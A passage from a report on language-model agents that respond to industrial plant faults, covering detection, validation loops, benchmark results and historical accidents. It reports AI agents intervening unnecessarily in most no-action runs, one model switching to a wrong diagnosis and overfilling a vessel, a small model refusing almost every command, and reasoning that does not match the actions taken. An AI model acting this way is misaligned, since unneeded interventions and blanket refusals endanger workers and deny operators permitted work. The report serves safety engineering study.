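| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
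| Both of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Redundancy helps less when a common cause, a single event, disables several sensors together. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's 1% error probability comes from a cause that affects all three, such as a wrong calibration procedure or a shared power supply. The false-trip probability then rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%, and four-fifths of it comes from the common cause. Adding a fourth or fifth identical sensor would not reduce that part.

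Buncefield's two protections, a gauge and a switch, were meant to be independent. But the same contractor maintained the gauge and had installed the switch, and the same site management oversaw both without an effective system for recording faults.

Response agents make it easy to overlook that matching readings may have a common cause. An agent may read the reactor's temperature from the controller, the operator display and the plant's historical database, and find that all three agree. If all three values come from one sensor, their agreement adds no evidence about the temperature.

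### When normal changes

A baseline describes how a factory ran in the past, but production rates vary, equipment wears and the weather changes. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues, 2026) notes that such changes can produce scores that look just like those of a real fault. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes a monitoring system used in electricity production and attributes most of its false positives to events unlike the training data.

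If the agent relearns what is normal to remedy this, it can come to treat a fault as normal. Suppose deposits in the reactor's jacket have left the cooling valve fully open, and the temperature rises by 0.05 °C a day. If the agent sets its threshold three degrees above the average of the last 30 days, the threshold will stay more than two degrees above the current temperature for as long as this drift continues. After 200 days the reactor runs at 90 °C, the level of the operator alarm, while the agent's threshold has risen to about 92 °C. The temperature would have regularly exceeded the original fixed threshold of 83 °C after two months.

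Jensen and colleagues use a threshold that adjusts to changing operating conditions while the detector runs. Engineers could make such a threshold ignore large excursions when it updates, so that a sudden fault doesn't become part of the baseline. This would protect less against wear, which may never produce a large excursion. A fixed limit on how far the baseline may move would detect the reactor's deposits, as would comparing the current temperature with the temperature on the day the jacket was last cleaned.

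A change of product can make the old baseline wrong within an hour. Islam and Carden simulated a plant that makes two products in three proportions, or modes. They trained one general detector on all three modes and a separate detector for each mode, then switched modes without signalling the change to the monitoring system. In the worst case, the general detector flagged only 2 of 9 switches, because it had learned to accept every mode as normal. The mode-specific detectors flagged all 9. For ordinary faults the difference was smaller and neither approach did well, with F1 scores of 0.46 and 0.53.

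Product-specific detectors depend on correct information about what the plant is making. If the wrong product is selected, they would flag a whole production run as a fault, and an agent might try to correct it. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends suspending anomaly decisions after a change of regime and retraining on data from the new one. This is sensible for planned changes, but retraining after an unexplained change could make the detector treat a fault as normal. An agent could avoid this by retraining only when the production schedule or an engineer confirms the change.

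### Results outside the simulator

Most published accuracy figures come from simulators, mainly the Tennessee Eastman process, a model chemical plant. Real data are scarce because companies keep them confidential. Wagner, Hartung and colleagues released the first collection of labelled data from real chemical processes, including one running at the chemical company BASF, in *NoBOOM* (2025).

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan et al., 2026) compared 30 detectors on simulated data and on data from a small distillation plant in Germany. Their average F1 score was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the real plant, where no method exceeded 0.718 on any of the three datasets. The paper attributes the drop more to the nature of real faults than to the detectors. Faults in the simulator were sudden steps, while those in the plant developed gradually as the controllers compensated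 for them. The plant's sensors were also 5 to 20 times noisier.

Blakely reached a similar result with artificial disturbances designed to resemble cyberattacks. Detection rates on the simulator did not carry over to a real sodium test facility, even with the same false-alarm limit. The detectors' ranking partly carried over, so a simulator may help a factory choose a method without showing how well that method will work.

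The studies disagree about which type of method is best. Neural networks scored higher on the distillation data, with a best average of 0.624 against 0.562 for the simpler methods, and their lead was far wider on Krasnikov and colleagues' machines. In Blakely's tests, neural networks did worse than classical methods such as PCA. The studies used different processes, faults and measures, so it is hard to recommend one method for every factory.

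Even the scores from real plants probably make the detectors look more reliable than they would be in everyday use. Abnormal readings made up between 25% and 41% of Hartung and colleagues' test data, and nearly half of Krasnikov and colleagues' test runs were abnormal. A detector with 60% precision and 60% recall on data that are 40% abnormal raises false alarms on about 27% of normal readings. In a plant where 1 reading in 10,000 is abnormal, only about 1 in 4,400 of that detector's alarms would be correct.

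## How does an agent turn an alarm into a command, and how well does it choose?

After a monitor flags an abnormal reading, a response agent must turn the alarm into a command for the plant's equipment. In published simulations, small language models released in 2024 and 2025 found an acceptable response to most faults, and a 2026 model kept a simulated chemical plant within its limits in every run. Engineers had given these models a short list of permitted actions and well-organised data. A model chooses much worse when a relevant fact is missing, and it can respond badly even after diagnosing a fault correctly.

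### From alarm to command

A language model takes in text and produces text, so other software has to translate between the model and the machines. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes the usual method. Software inserts current plant data into a prompt template that contains the model's standing instructions. The model replies in a prescribed format, and a program converts the reply into a machine-readable command.

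In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas and colleagues divide the work into seven steps. Planning and action are the main steps that need a language model.

1. Monitoring: conventional software compares the readings with their baselines and passes on the symptom and the fault.
2. Retrieval: the agent queries a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about the plant, such as which valve feeds which vessel and which limits apply. Only the facts relevant to the fault go into the prompt.
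3. Planning: the model chooses an operating state that the plant can still reach, such as "reduced production", and a route to it.
4. Action: a separate call to the model turns the plan into commands, which switch pumps and valves or change setpoints.
5. Check: software tries the commands on a digital twin, a simulation kept in step with the real plant. Fixed rules then decide whether the predicted result is acceptable.
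6. Retry: if the rules reject the commands, the reason goes into the next prompt and the model tries again.
7. Fallback: if no proposal passes within the allowed time or number of tries, a fixed safety response takes over.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, write the same loop as three formulas. Without their time subscripts, these are:

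- p = Φ(x, f, R(K, x, f), h). The prompt p combines the plant's state x, the detected fault f, the relevant part R of the knowledge graph K, and the reasons h for any earlier rejections.
- a ~ π(· | p), where a belongs to A. Given the prompt, the model π proposes an action a from the set A of permitted actions. The sign ~ stands for the randomness in the model's answers.
- z = V(x, a, K, M). The validator V, a component outside the model, accepts or rejects the action. It uses the plant's state, the knowledge graph and a model M of how the plant behaves.

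The command reaches the equipment only if z is "accept". Engineers choose A, K and V in advance, so much of the agent's behaviour depends on those choices and not on the language model.

Suppose the example reactor loses its cooling pump while the standby pump is away for repair. At 83 °C the monitor reports a rising temperature and no water flow, although the cooling valve is fully open. The model proposes lowering the temperature setpoint from 80 °C to 75 °C, which would normally increase cooling. The command is on the permitted list and the value is reasonable, but it would achieve nothing because the valve can't open any further. The digital twin predicts a trip, and the validator rejects the proposal.

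With that reason in its prompt, the model proposes closing the feed valve. This stops new material from entering the reactor, although the material already inside keeps producing heat. If the twin predicts that the temperature will peak below 100 °C, the validator accepts the proposal. Vyas and colleagues give this trade-off, reducing production instead of increasing cooling, as an example of a judgement that suits a language model.

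They also describe cases where a language model is the wrong tool, such as when a rule already covers the problem or the plant must react within milliseconds. If the standby pump had been available, a programmed rule could have started it within seconds.

### Tests with small models

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) tested planning alone in an early version of the loop. They generated 180 random diagrams of operating states and asked models for a route from a fault back to normal. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini always found a permitted route within five retries. But the diagrams don't represent heat or pressure, so a permitted route might still fail in a real vessel.

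Vyas and colleagues then tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on two plants with simulated physics. The first was a mixing module with four tanks, where the agent switched pumps and valves on or off. The second was a cooled reactor much like the example in this report, where the agent changed the setpoints for temperature, liquid level and inlet flow. The researchers ran each fault ten times with each model.

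| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing: failed pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing: degraded pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing: clogging | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mixing: leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing: published total | 60 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| Reactor: fouling that blocks heat transfer | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: degraded pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
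| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Reactor: total | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The five mixing faults account for only 50 of the 60 runs. The other ten are probably the fault-free trials that the researchers ran with each model beforehand, because the totals add up only if both models succeeded in all ten. Counting only the runs with faults, the scores would be 50 of 50 and 41 of 50.

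The researchers counted a reactor run as a success only if one of the model's own proposals passed the check before the agent reached its limit of five retries. If the fallback took over, they recorded a failure even when the plant kept running.

Average run times ranged from 31 to 54 seconds, depending on the fault. A single call to the model took two to four seconds, and database queries, simulation, retries and repeated steps took up the rest. On the example reactor, an agent that began at 83 °C and took 54 seconds would send its command at just under 85 °C, more than seven minutes before the trip.

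In the mixing module, GPT-4o-mini activated every pump and valve that its plan required, and its only wrong actuator commands were extra activations. When the main pump was degraded, the planning step chose a suitable operating state, but the action step often switched on the degraded pump as well. Of 184 activations in those runs, 71 were unnecessary. A check that only confirmed that the required equipment was running would have missed all 71. Vyas and colleagues suggest restricting the action step to the equipment that the chosen plan allows.

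The sensor fault caused a different error. The planning step routed liquid through a bypass although the normal route was still usable, and the action step carried out this plan without mistakes.

The models corrected some of these mistakes when they were told why a proposal had failed and tried again. GPT-4o-mini recovered from every rejected proposal when the fault was a clog or a leak, but never when the cooling valve was stuck. GPT-4.1-mini also needed about two retries on average with the stuck valve, but it succeeded every time.

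These results are encouraging but narrow. Even 50 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6% at 95% confidence. The runs covered only five faults, ten times each, so they reveal little about how the agents would handle others. The monitoring software also identified each fault for the agents, so they didn't have to diagnose it. The digital twin contained a model of each fault too, and no one can prepare such a model for an unforeseen fault.

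### What newer models can do

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini were small, cheap models when OpenAI released them and are far behind the models of late 2026. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026), who works for the chemical company SABIC, tested newer models on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process.

Software gave these models a summary of alarms, trends and the estimated time before each limit was reached, but no diagnosis of the problem. They could test an action on a simulator that did not include the actual disturbance. They could change setpoints, switch on protective control functions that engineers had prepared, cut production in stages, do nothing or shut the plant down.

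The test had 13 scenarios, each run three times. Basic controllers alone kept the plant within its limits in 24 of the 39 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in all 39 when set to reason at length and in 38 when set to reason briefly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also did so in all 39, for about seven cents a run, and GLM-5.2 did so in 37. Removing the validator did not change Sonnet 5's result, which was again 39 of 39.

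A fixed table of rules, using the same summary and actions, also kept the plant within its limits. It named the right cause in only 2 of the 15 runs that would otherwise have ended in a trip, whereas Sonnet 5 named it in all 15. Sonnet 5's score is somewhat generous, because Alhazmi counted a diagnosis as correct if the model gave it at any point in the run. The comparison makes it hard to justify a language model with this test, because the rule table was good enough for faults that have a prepared remedy. A model's better diagnosis should matter most for faults with no prepared remedy, but the test did not include any.

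The four model set-ups caused three trips in 156 runs:

- Sonnet 5, reasoning briefly, blamed a sticking valve when the real problem was the mix of reactants.
- GLM-5.2 intervened in a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and its actions drained a vessel.
- In another run, GLM-5.2 made the correct diagnosis and began the right response, then switched to a wrong diagnosis and overfilled a vessel.

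The validator accepted every action the models carried out in these runs. In GLM-5.2's two failures, the harm built up over a series of actions that were each acceptable on their own.

The models also acted too readily. They intervened in 42 of the 60 runs where the right response was to do nothing. Only one intervention caused a trip, but a plant may have several false alarms a day. At one trip per 60 harmless events, three such events a day would cause a trip about every 20 days. One trip is too few to estimate a real rate, but even a small risk per event can add up when an agent intervenes this often.

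The simulated plant was also slow. In one scenario it took about six hours to trip under the basic controllers, so the three minutes Alhazmi allowed for each decision hardly mattered. But on the example reactor, three minutes would use up 6 of the 17 degrees between the agent's threshold and the trip.

### What the model can't see

An agent's choice depends heavily on the information in its prompt. *FactoryBench* (2026) gave models a machine's description and sensor data, then asked them to name the cause of a fault and write a repair procedure from their own knowledge. The best of six models scored 21.5%. Vyas and colleagues' much smaller models did well partly because the knowledge graph gave them the permitted states and commands.

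How the data is presented also affects what the agent does. In one of Alhazmi's scenarios, operators had ordered a new product composition, but Sonnet 5 did nothing in all three runs, and the composition ended 13.6 percentage points from its target. The summary gave the target and the measured value but not the difference between them. After Alhazmi added the difference, the model corrected the composition to within 0.2 points of the target in all three runs.

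Sonnet 5 could have worked out that difference itself, but no model can make up for a fact that is missing from its input altogether. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of a light curtain, a set of protective beams in front of a machine. The same command, "set machine speed to 100 RPM", may be carried out if the beams are clear but must be refused if something, perhaps a worker's arm, is blocking them.

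The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a command c is safe in state s₁ and unsafe in state s₂, and a judge sees only c. A judge that follows a fixed rule must give the same answer both times. "Allow" is wrong in s₂ and "deny" is wrong in s₁, so the judge always makes one mistake. Guessing doesn't help. If the judge allows the command with probability q, it is right in s₁ with probability q and in s₂ with probability 1 − q, so the expected number of correct answers is

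q + (1 − q) = 1 out of 2

Two independent guesses are both right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. This limit is the same for a small model, a large model and a human expert.

Taukoor and colleagues tested four open models on 15 pairs of cases from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair combined one command with two machine states that required opposite answers. A model scored a point only if it got both right. The researchers asked each question five times and used the most common answer.

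| Model | Command only | With safety rules | With rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Without the machine state, the two prompts in each pair were identical, so the three points scored were luck. When the prompts included the state, three of the models improved, but Llama still refused almost everything. A short program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right, but the same rules had defined the correct answers.

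Ordinary accuracy figures can hide this problem. Given only the command, Mistral Small refused all 50 test cases and Mistral 7B allowed all 50, so neither model could tell any pair apart. Mistral Small was right 66% of the time and Mistral 7B 34% only because 33 of the 50 cases were unsafe, yet these figures make Mistral Small look much safer.

These four models are also small. A leading model of late 2026 would probably score higher when given the machine state, but it would score no higher when given only the command. On the example reactor, "open the feed valve" is routine while cooling water flows and dangerous when it doesn't, so a filter that reads only the agent's commands can't protect the reactor. Taukoor and colleagues cite a design for a spray-coating machine in which a language model changes the settings with no safety check between the model and the controller.

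The same argument applies to the agent's choice of action. At 84 °C, starting the standby pump is right if the main pump has failed but useless if the cooling valve is stuck shut. An agent that receives only the temperature can't tell which fault has occurred. Adding a water flow reading wouldn't help, because the flow would be zero in both cases. The agent also needs to know the valve's actual position and whether the main pump is running.

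The information must also be current. Taukoor and colleagues supplied complete, up-to-date values, but a minute-old reading may show a clear light curtain when a worker has since reached through it. They therefore want designers to ensure that a change in the machine's state between the check and the action cannot make the decision wrong.

### When a correct diagnosis leads to a wrong action

An agent can have all the facts, describe a problem accurately and still choose badly. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls this the knowing-doing gap. The researchers had a model calculate a score for each option, then checked whether it picked the highest-scoring one.

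*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) separates three causes of a bad choice, which need different remedies. On the example reactor with a failed pump, they might look like this:

| Cause | What the agent does | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief about the state | Assumes the pump is running and waits | Better sensors or diagnosis |
| Wrong preference | Recognises the failure but keeps the feed open to protect production | Clearer priorities |
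| Correct information that does not determine the choice | Reports the failed pump, then asks for more cooling | A separate check of the action |

The last cause is possible because a model writes its diagnosis and its command one after the other, and nothing forces the command to follow from the diagnosis. The written reasoning may also not reflect the calculation that produced the answer, so an operator who reads a convincing explanation in the log still has to check the command itself.

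*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested models on factual questions about the same situations in which they had to act. Every strong system erred mainly by choosing the wrong action despite answering the questions correctly. Depending on the system and the situation, the models failed to combine facts, followed irrelevant cues or pursued the wrong intermediate goal.

Choosing an action also requires a prediction of its effects, which a diagnosis doesn't provide. Vyas and Mercangöz describe an agent that lowered the level setpoint of a leaking drum, so the controller drained it faster and the plant tripped after about 23 minutes instead of 46.

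Tests in other fields give some idea of the size of the gap between diagnosis and action. In *SREGym* (2026), agents repaired 68% to 89% of the computer-system faults they had diagnosed correctly, depending on the agent, and 22% to 62% of those they had diagnosed wrongly. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer-treatment decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, the models mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but left it out of their decision. The most cautious models did this most often. Bolder models did it less often, partly because they committed to an action more readily, and that action was often wrong.

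Some of the gap may be due to late diagnosis. In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a simulation of stock ordering, four models detected 84% to 88% of hidden supply problems, usually within a week, yet shelves could still run empty after a correct diagnosis. An order placed weeks earlier might already have made the shortage unavoidable, and the problems the models diagnosed correctly also tended to be more severe. Similarly, an agent that correctly identifies the reactor's failed pump at 98 °C has one minute left to act before the trip.

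An agent can also correct a symptom without identifying its cause. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 restored a set of 20 simulated organisms to health but identified the underlying fault in only 55% of them. In a factory, such a repair can hide a problem. If an agent keeps cutting the feed to a reactor whose jacket is slowly clogging, the temperature stays normal while the clogging gets worse. A record of repeated feed cuts would give maintenance staff a reason to inspect the jacket.

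The preference problem is more basic in reinforcement-learning controllers, like the one at Yokkaichi, because engineers have to express everything they want as a numerical reward. The controller learns to run close to the limit if the reward for production is too high compared with the penalty for a trip, and it may learn to make almost nothing if the penalty is too high. Vyas and colleagues say that such controllers also need a lot of training experience and often don't transfer well to other plants. A language-model agent needs no new training for each plant, and engineers can write its priorities in plain language. Alhazmi's instructions rank safety first and profit last, and in the dangerous scenarios Sonnet 5 ran one reactant feed about 19% lower than the plant's expert-designed control did. Engineers can read and change such an instruction much more easily than a trained controller's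 weights, but they still have to test whether the model follows it.

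## How can an automatic response hurt people?

An automatic response can injure someone even if the software works as designed. It may start a machine while a person is inside, or stop a process that has to keep running. It may repeat an action because a sensor is wrong, conflict with another controller, or hide a growing fault until there is no time to deal with it. The accidents described below all involved conventional automation and human decisions, not language models, but a response agent that controls similar equipment could cause similar harm.

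### Starting a machine with someone inside

On 18 June 2016, a robot crushed Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator at Ajin USA, a car-parts plant in Cusseta, Alabama, and she died the next day. She had worked there for about three months. *Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*, a ruling by a judge of the US Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, describes the accident. A sensor fault had stopped a machine in one of the plant's robotic cells, gated enclosures where robots weld dashboards. Several workers, including two supervisors, went in to find the problem, and Elsea followed about a minute later. She was standing half a metre from a supervisor when a robot started and its arm pinned her against another machine.

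Lockout exists to prevent this. Before entering a machine, workers cut off its energy and attach personal padlocks so that nobody can restore it. At Ajin, they had to put the robots on hold, switch the control panel to manual and open an interlocked gate, which kept the robots off while it stood open. Each person then had to hang their own lock on the gate so that it couldn't close until the last person had come out. According to the judge, the interlocked gate was at the back of the cell. Camera footage showed the workers entering at the front, and none of them used a lock.

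Workers at the plant routinely skipped lockout. They had done so at least five times in the previous 15 minutes, in front of supervisors who didn't intervene, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*. Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful safety violation and admitted that the robot could not have started if the workers had followed the procedure. In *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023), OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, blames shortcuts that the company took to minimise downtime.

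Companies would want a response agent for the same reason, to get a stopped cell running again quickly. But the signals that suggest a restart can be misleading. At Ajin, welding dust often covered the sensors that detected parts, and workers fixed this by removing the part and wiping the sensor by hand. When a sensor starts working again, an agent that reads only the cell's signals would see a fault that has cleared, even though a worker may still be standing beside the sensor.

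An agent that restarts equipment would therefore need to determine why the machine stopped, whether anyone's lock is still on a gate and whether the cell is empty. It is hard to be sure that a cell is empty. Light curtains protected workers who reached some of Ajin's sensors from the front of the cell, but not the sensor that Elsea was trying to clear, so someone could have been inside while the curtain was unbroken. A camera would help, but perhaps not enough. Suppose workers enter a cell ten times a day on 250 days a year, and the camera fails to detect a person on one visit in 1,000. If the agent tried to restart the cell during every visit, it would do so an average of 2.5 times a year with an undetected person inside.

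Lockout protects workers whether or not the system detects them, because a mistaken start command has no effect while the energy is off and a lock is in place. But it works only if people use it, and an agent that restarts cells by itself would make skipping a lock more dangerous.

### Stopping a process that has to keep running

Switching off machinery can cause an accident because a chemical reaction can continue after the machinery stops. In July 1976, staff at the Icmesa chemical plant near Seveso, Italy, shut down a reactor part-way through a batch because the plant was closing for the weekend. The operating procedures required them either to leave all the solvent in or to finish removing it and quench the reaction before shutting down, according to IChemE. Instead, they left the contents at 158 °C without stirring or active cooling. About six and a half hours later, a bursting disc,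 which gives way to relieve pressure, ruptured and released the contents. The cloud contaminated about 1,800 hectares. It contained dioxin, a highly toxic substance, according to HSE's *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*.

A process plant needs what Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, calls a sequenced shutdown. Perez, a legal scholar, compares it with the red button on an escalator, which anyone may press because stopping is generally safe. In a chemical plant, the running process holds heat, pressure and reactive material in check, and an abrupt halt can release them. Engineers therefore fix the order of the steps in advance, and trained operators and automatic protections carry them out until the plant reaches a defined safe state. For the example reactor, the sequence might be:

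1. Close the feed valve so that no new material enters.
2. Keep the stirrer and the cooling running while the material inside reacts.
3. Confirm that the reaction has finished, for example by checking that the cooling water no longer carries away heat.
4. Cool the contents, then stop the stirrer and the cooling pump.

An agent that cut the power to everything at 83 °C would stop the cooling pump first instead of last. The vessel would rupture 18.5 minutes later unless the trip worked.

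Stopping the agent itself can cause a similar problem. Perez points out that halted software leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. If an agent opens a drain valve for 60 seconds and an engineer switches the agent off after 20, the valve stays open unless something else closes it.

Other equipment may also depend on a machine in ways the person stopping it doesn't see. Perez describes how firefighters in Quebec shut down a burning locomotive on a parked oil train in July 2013, following the railway's instructions. The locomotive had been supplying air to the brakes. As the pressure leaked away, the train rolled downhill into Lac-Mégantic and derailed. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

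### An explosion during standby

Even a standby state designed by engineers can be unsafe. On 18 February 2015, part of the ExxonMobil refinery in Torrance, California, exploded two days after the control system automatically put a processing unit into a mode called "Safe Park". The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) published its investigation as *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017).

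The unit used a hot powdered catalyst to break heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. The catalyst circulated between a side full of flammable hydrocarbons and a side supplied with air. Exhaust gas from the air side went through an electrostatic precipitator, which removes dust with charged plates. These plates produce sparks in normal use, so hydrocarbons had to stay out of the precipitator.

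On 16 February, vibration in a turbine reached its limit. The control system closed the valves between the two sides, stopped the feed, shut down the air blower and injected steam. Steam pressure and a plug of catalyst on top of a closed valve should then have held the hydrocarbons back. The plug failed within minutes because abrasive powder had worn away about 100 square centimetres of the valve over six years, and the catalyst drained through it.

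People weakened the second barrier two days later. Workers had to fit a metal plate at a pipe joint before the turbine inspection, but steam was escaping from the joint. To let them reach it, a supervisor had the main steam flow cut from about 20,000 to 7,500 pounds an hour. This was well above the 2,000-pound minimum in a 2012 procedure, but ExxonMobil had never calculated whether that minimum was enough. This time, a leaking heat exchanger had raised the pressure on the hydrocarbon side to about twice its 2012 level. Hydrocarbons flowed backward through the worn valve.

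The first gas alarm on a worker's personal monitor sounded at 8:07. Staff began evacuating at about 8:40 and increased the steam, but the precipitator exploded at 8:48. Four contractors sought first aid for injuries suffered while fleeing. A large piece of debris landed close to tanks of hydrofluoric acid, which can kill at low concentrations.

The automatic response closed the valve and started the steam as programmed, and later human decisions removed the remaining protection. The accident is therefore weak evidence against automation itself, but it shows how a plant can appear safe when it isn't. The valve was in its closed position although its plug was gone, and the steam flow was above the written minimum although the pressure was too low. An agent that checked only valve position and steam flow would have accepted both readings.

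CSB suggests monitoring the barriers directly by measuring the pressure difference across each one. But better measurements would not have been enough. The control-room display already showed no catalyst in the reactor, and managers knew that the valve leaked, but no procedure required them to shut the unit down completely if the plug was missing. They also wanted to keep the unit in standby so that it could resume production sooner.

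Safe Park didn't switch off the precipitator, so it stayed on throughout. CSB later reported that the refinery's next owner changed the control logic so that the precipitator loses power when the air blower stops.

In 2018, a similar unit exploded during a shutdown at the Superior refinery in Wisconsin and injured 36 workers, according to Jasi in *CSB identifies six key safety issues*. There, air flowed into the hydrocarbon side. When CSB compared the accidents, it noted that hazard analyses at both refineries had considered a failure of the same kind of valve. An agent's designers should not assume that a shutdown is safe just because someone has listed its hazards.

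### Repeating an action because a sensor is wrong

The best-documented case of repeated action on a false reading comes from aviation. A flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time and could act again after the pilots had corrected it. False readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on two airline flights, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

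Perez attributes the problem to the design of the whole system, including how the software interacted with the sensor and the pilots, rather than to one defective part. Regulators grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash. It returned to service only after software changes, new training and recertification. The revised software compares two sensors and acts only once per event.

A factory agent could make the same mistake more slowly. Suppose the agent on the example reactor has its own temperature sensor, which sticks at 84 °C while the contents are at 80 °C. The basic control system has a separate sensor, which is accurate. The agent lowers the setpoint by 1 °C, waits two minutes and checks again. The reading hasn't changed, so it lowers the setpoint again. After 20 steps over 40 minutes, the control system is holding the contents at 60 °C.

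Overcooling a reactor can be dangerous because the cold slows the reaction while new material keeps arriving. The unreacted material accumulates and can release its heat later if the vessel warms up. Limiting the size of each step would not prevent this, but limiting the total change to 5 °C would stop the agent after five steps. The agent could also check whether its action has changed the reading. If it hasn't, the sensor may be faulty, and the agent should call someone before trying again.

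*Shadow operator* (2023) describes an accident at an air separation plant, which splits air into gases such as oxygen and nitrogen. An automatic controller changed the plant's production rate under an operator's supervision. The controller relied heavily on one measurement, and on one occasion that measurement was wrong and the controller's response caused a nitrogen blockage. An indicator of the blockage fell below 97%, where an alarm sounds, and then below 92%, where the plant must stop production immediately.

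The paper's account of the accident mentions no injuries. Its explanation of the cause is an inference from the plant's recorded measurements, which is weaker evidence than an official investigation would provide. According to the paper, the controller performed admirably most of the time, which may have made the operator less likely to expect the wrong decision.

### Two sensible actions that conflict

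Two controllers can each make a reasonable change and together create a danger that neither would have caused alone. Suppose one agent on the example reactor manages safety and another manages production. Each minute, 10 kg of raw material enters the vessel and, at 80 °C, 20% of the unreacted material inside reacts. The amount of unreacted material holds steady at 50 kg, because 20% of 50 kg is 10 kg. If the reaction slows by half with every 10 °C of cooling, only 5% reacts each minute at 60 °C.

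Unreacted material is a store of heat. Without cooling, 10 kg reacting each minute warms the contents by 2 °C a minute, so each kilogram can add 0.2 °C. If the cooling fails and the feed valve closes at the same moment, the temperature will eventually peak at

T + 0.2 × F / k

where T is the starting temperature, F is the earlier feed in kilograms a minute and k is the fraction that was reacting each minute.

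| Situation | Temperature | Feed per minute | Fraction reacting per minute | Unreacted material | Peak if cooling fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80 °C | 10 kg | 20% | 50 kg | 90 °C |
| Only the safety agent acts | 60 °C | 10 kg | 5% | 200 kg | 100 °C |
| Only the production agent acts | 80 °C | 20 kg | 20% | 100 kg | 100 °C |
| Both act | 60 °C | 20 kg | 5% | 400 kg | 140 °C |

The safety agent lowers the setpoint to 60 °C because the water supply has been unreliable and a cooler vessel seems to leave more time before the trip. Output falls, so the production agent doubles the feed. Either change alone would give a peak of 100 °C, well below the 120 °C at which the vessel would rupture, but the two together give a peak of 140 °C.

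Nearly 400 kg of unreacted material would build up within about an hour. The display would show a steady 60 °C as long as the cooling worked. If the cooling failed, the contents would be warming by about 32 °C a minute when they reached the trip temperature. The vessel would rupture less than half a minute later, whereas the trip has ten minutes to take effect in the ordinary cooling failure.

A validator that calculated the peak from the reactor's actual temperature and feed would reject the second change. But if separate validators checked both changes at the same moment, each would use the old value of the other setting and approve its change. The plant needs a single check that takes every agent's pending commands into account. This matters at sites such as the Fadhili gas plant, where several AI agents already control one process.

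Two separate jobs combined in a similar way at Torrance. The crew working on the turbine reduced the steam, which let hydrocarbons reach the precipitator. The hydrocarbons mixed with air from boiler fans, which the CSB says staff were running for a different troubleshooting task.

### Hiding a fault until no margin is left

A controller can hide a slowly clogging cooling jacket by opening the water valve further, but this uses up the plant's reserve of cooling. Suppose the example reactor's jacket can remove 200% of the reaction's normal heat output when clean, and deposits reduce this by two percentage points a week. The temperature then stays at 80 °C for 50 weeks.

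Suppose the reaction occasionally produces 20% more heat than normal for an hour. Until week 40, the jacket can remove all of it. In week 45, the jacket can remove only 110% of the normal heat, and the contents warm by 0.2 °C a minute. By week 50, they warm by 0.4 °C a minute and reach the trip temperature in 50 minutes. The same disturbance that nobody noticed for nine months now causes a shutdown. An operator who opened the valve by hand each week would probably have seen the reserve shrinking. If an agent makes the adjustments, it should report how much of the valve's range is left.

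Compensation can also delay a person's response to a sudden fault. Suppose the cooling pump fails and the agent opens a small backup tank of water at 83 °C, which halves the warming rate from 2 °C to 1 °C a minute. The operator alarm at 90 °C then sounds 8.5 minutes after the failure instead of five. If the tank runs dry at that moment, warming returns to 2 °C a minute, and the operator still has only five minutes before the trip but no backup water. If the agent had alerted the operator when it opened the tank, the operator would have had seven more minutes to respond.

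Faults can stay hidden without an agent too. The worn valve at Torrance normally stood partly open to regulate the flow of catalyst, so it didn't need to seal until the unit went into standby. ExxonMobil tested the valve by partly closing it while the unit ran, which showed that it could move but not that it could seal. The company had planned four to five years between overhauls, but was in the seventh year when the valve failed.

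A new problem may also look like a familiar one. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms warned of high pressure inside a building. Staff blamed a long-standing problem with condensed liquid in the pipes, according to the investigation that Perez quotes. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. A language-model agent that relied on old maintenance notes could easily make the same mistake.

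### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

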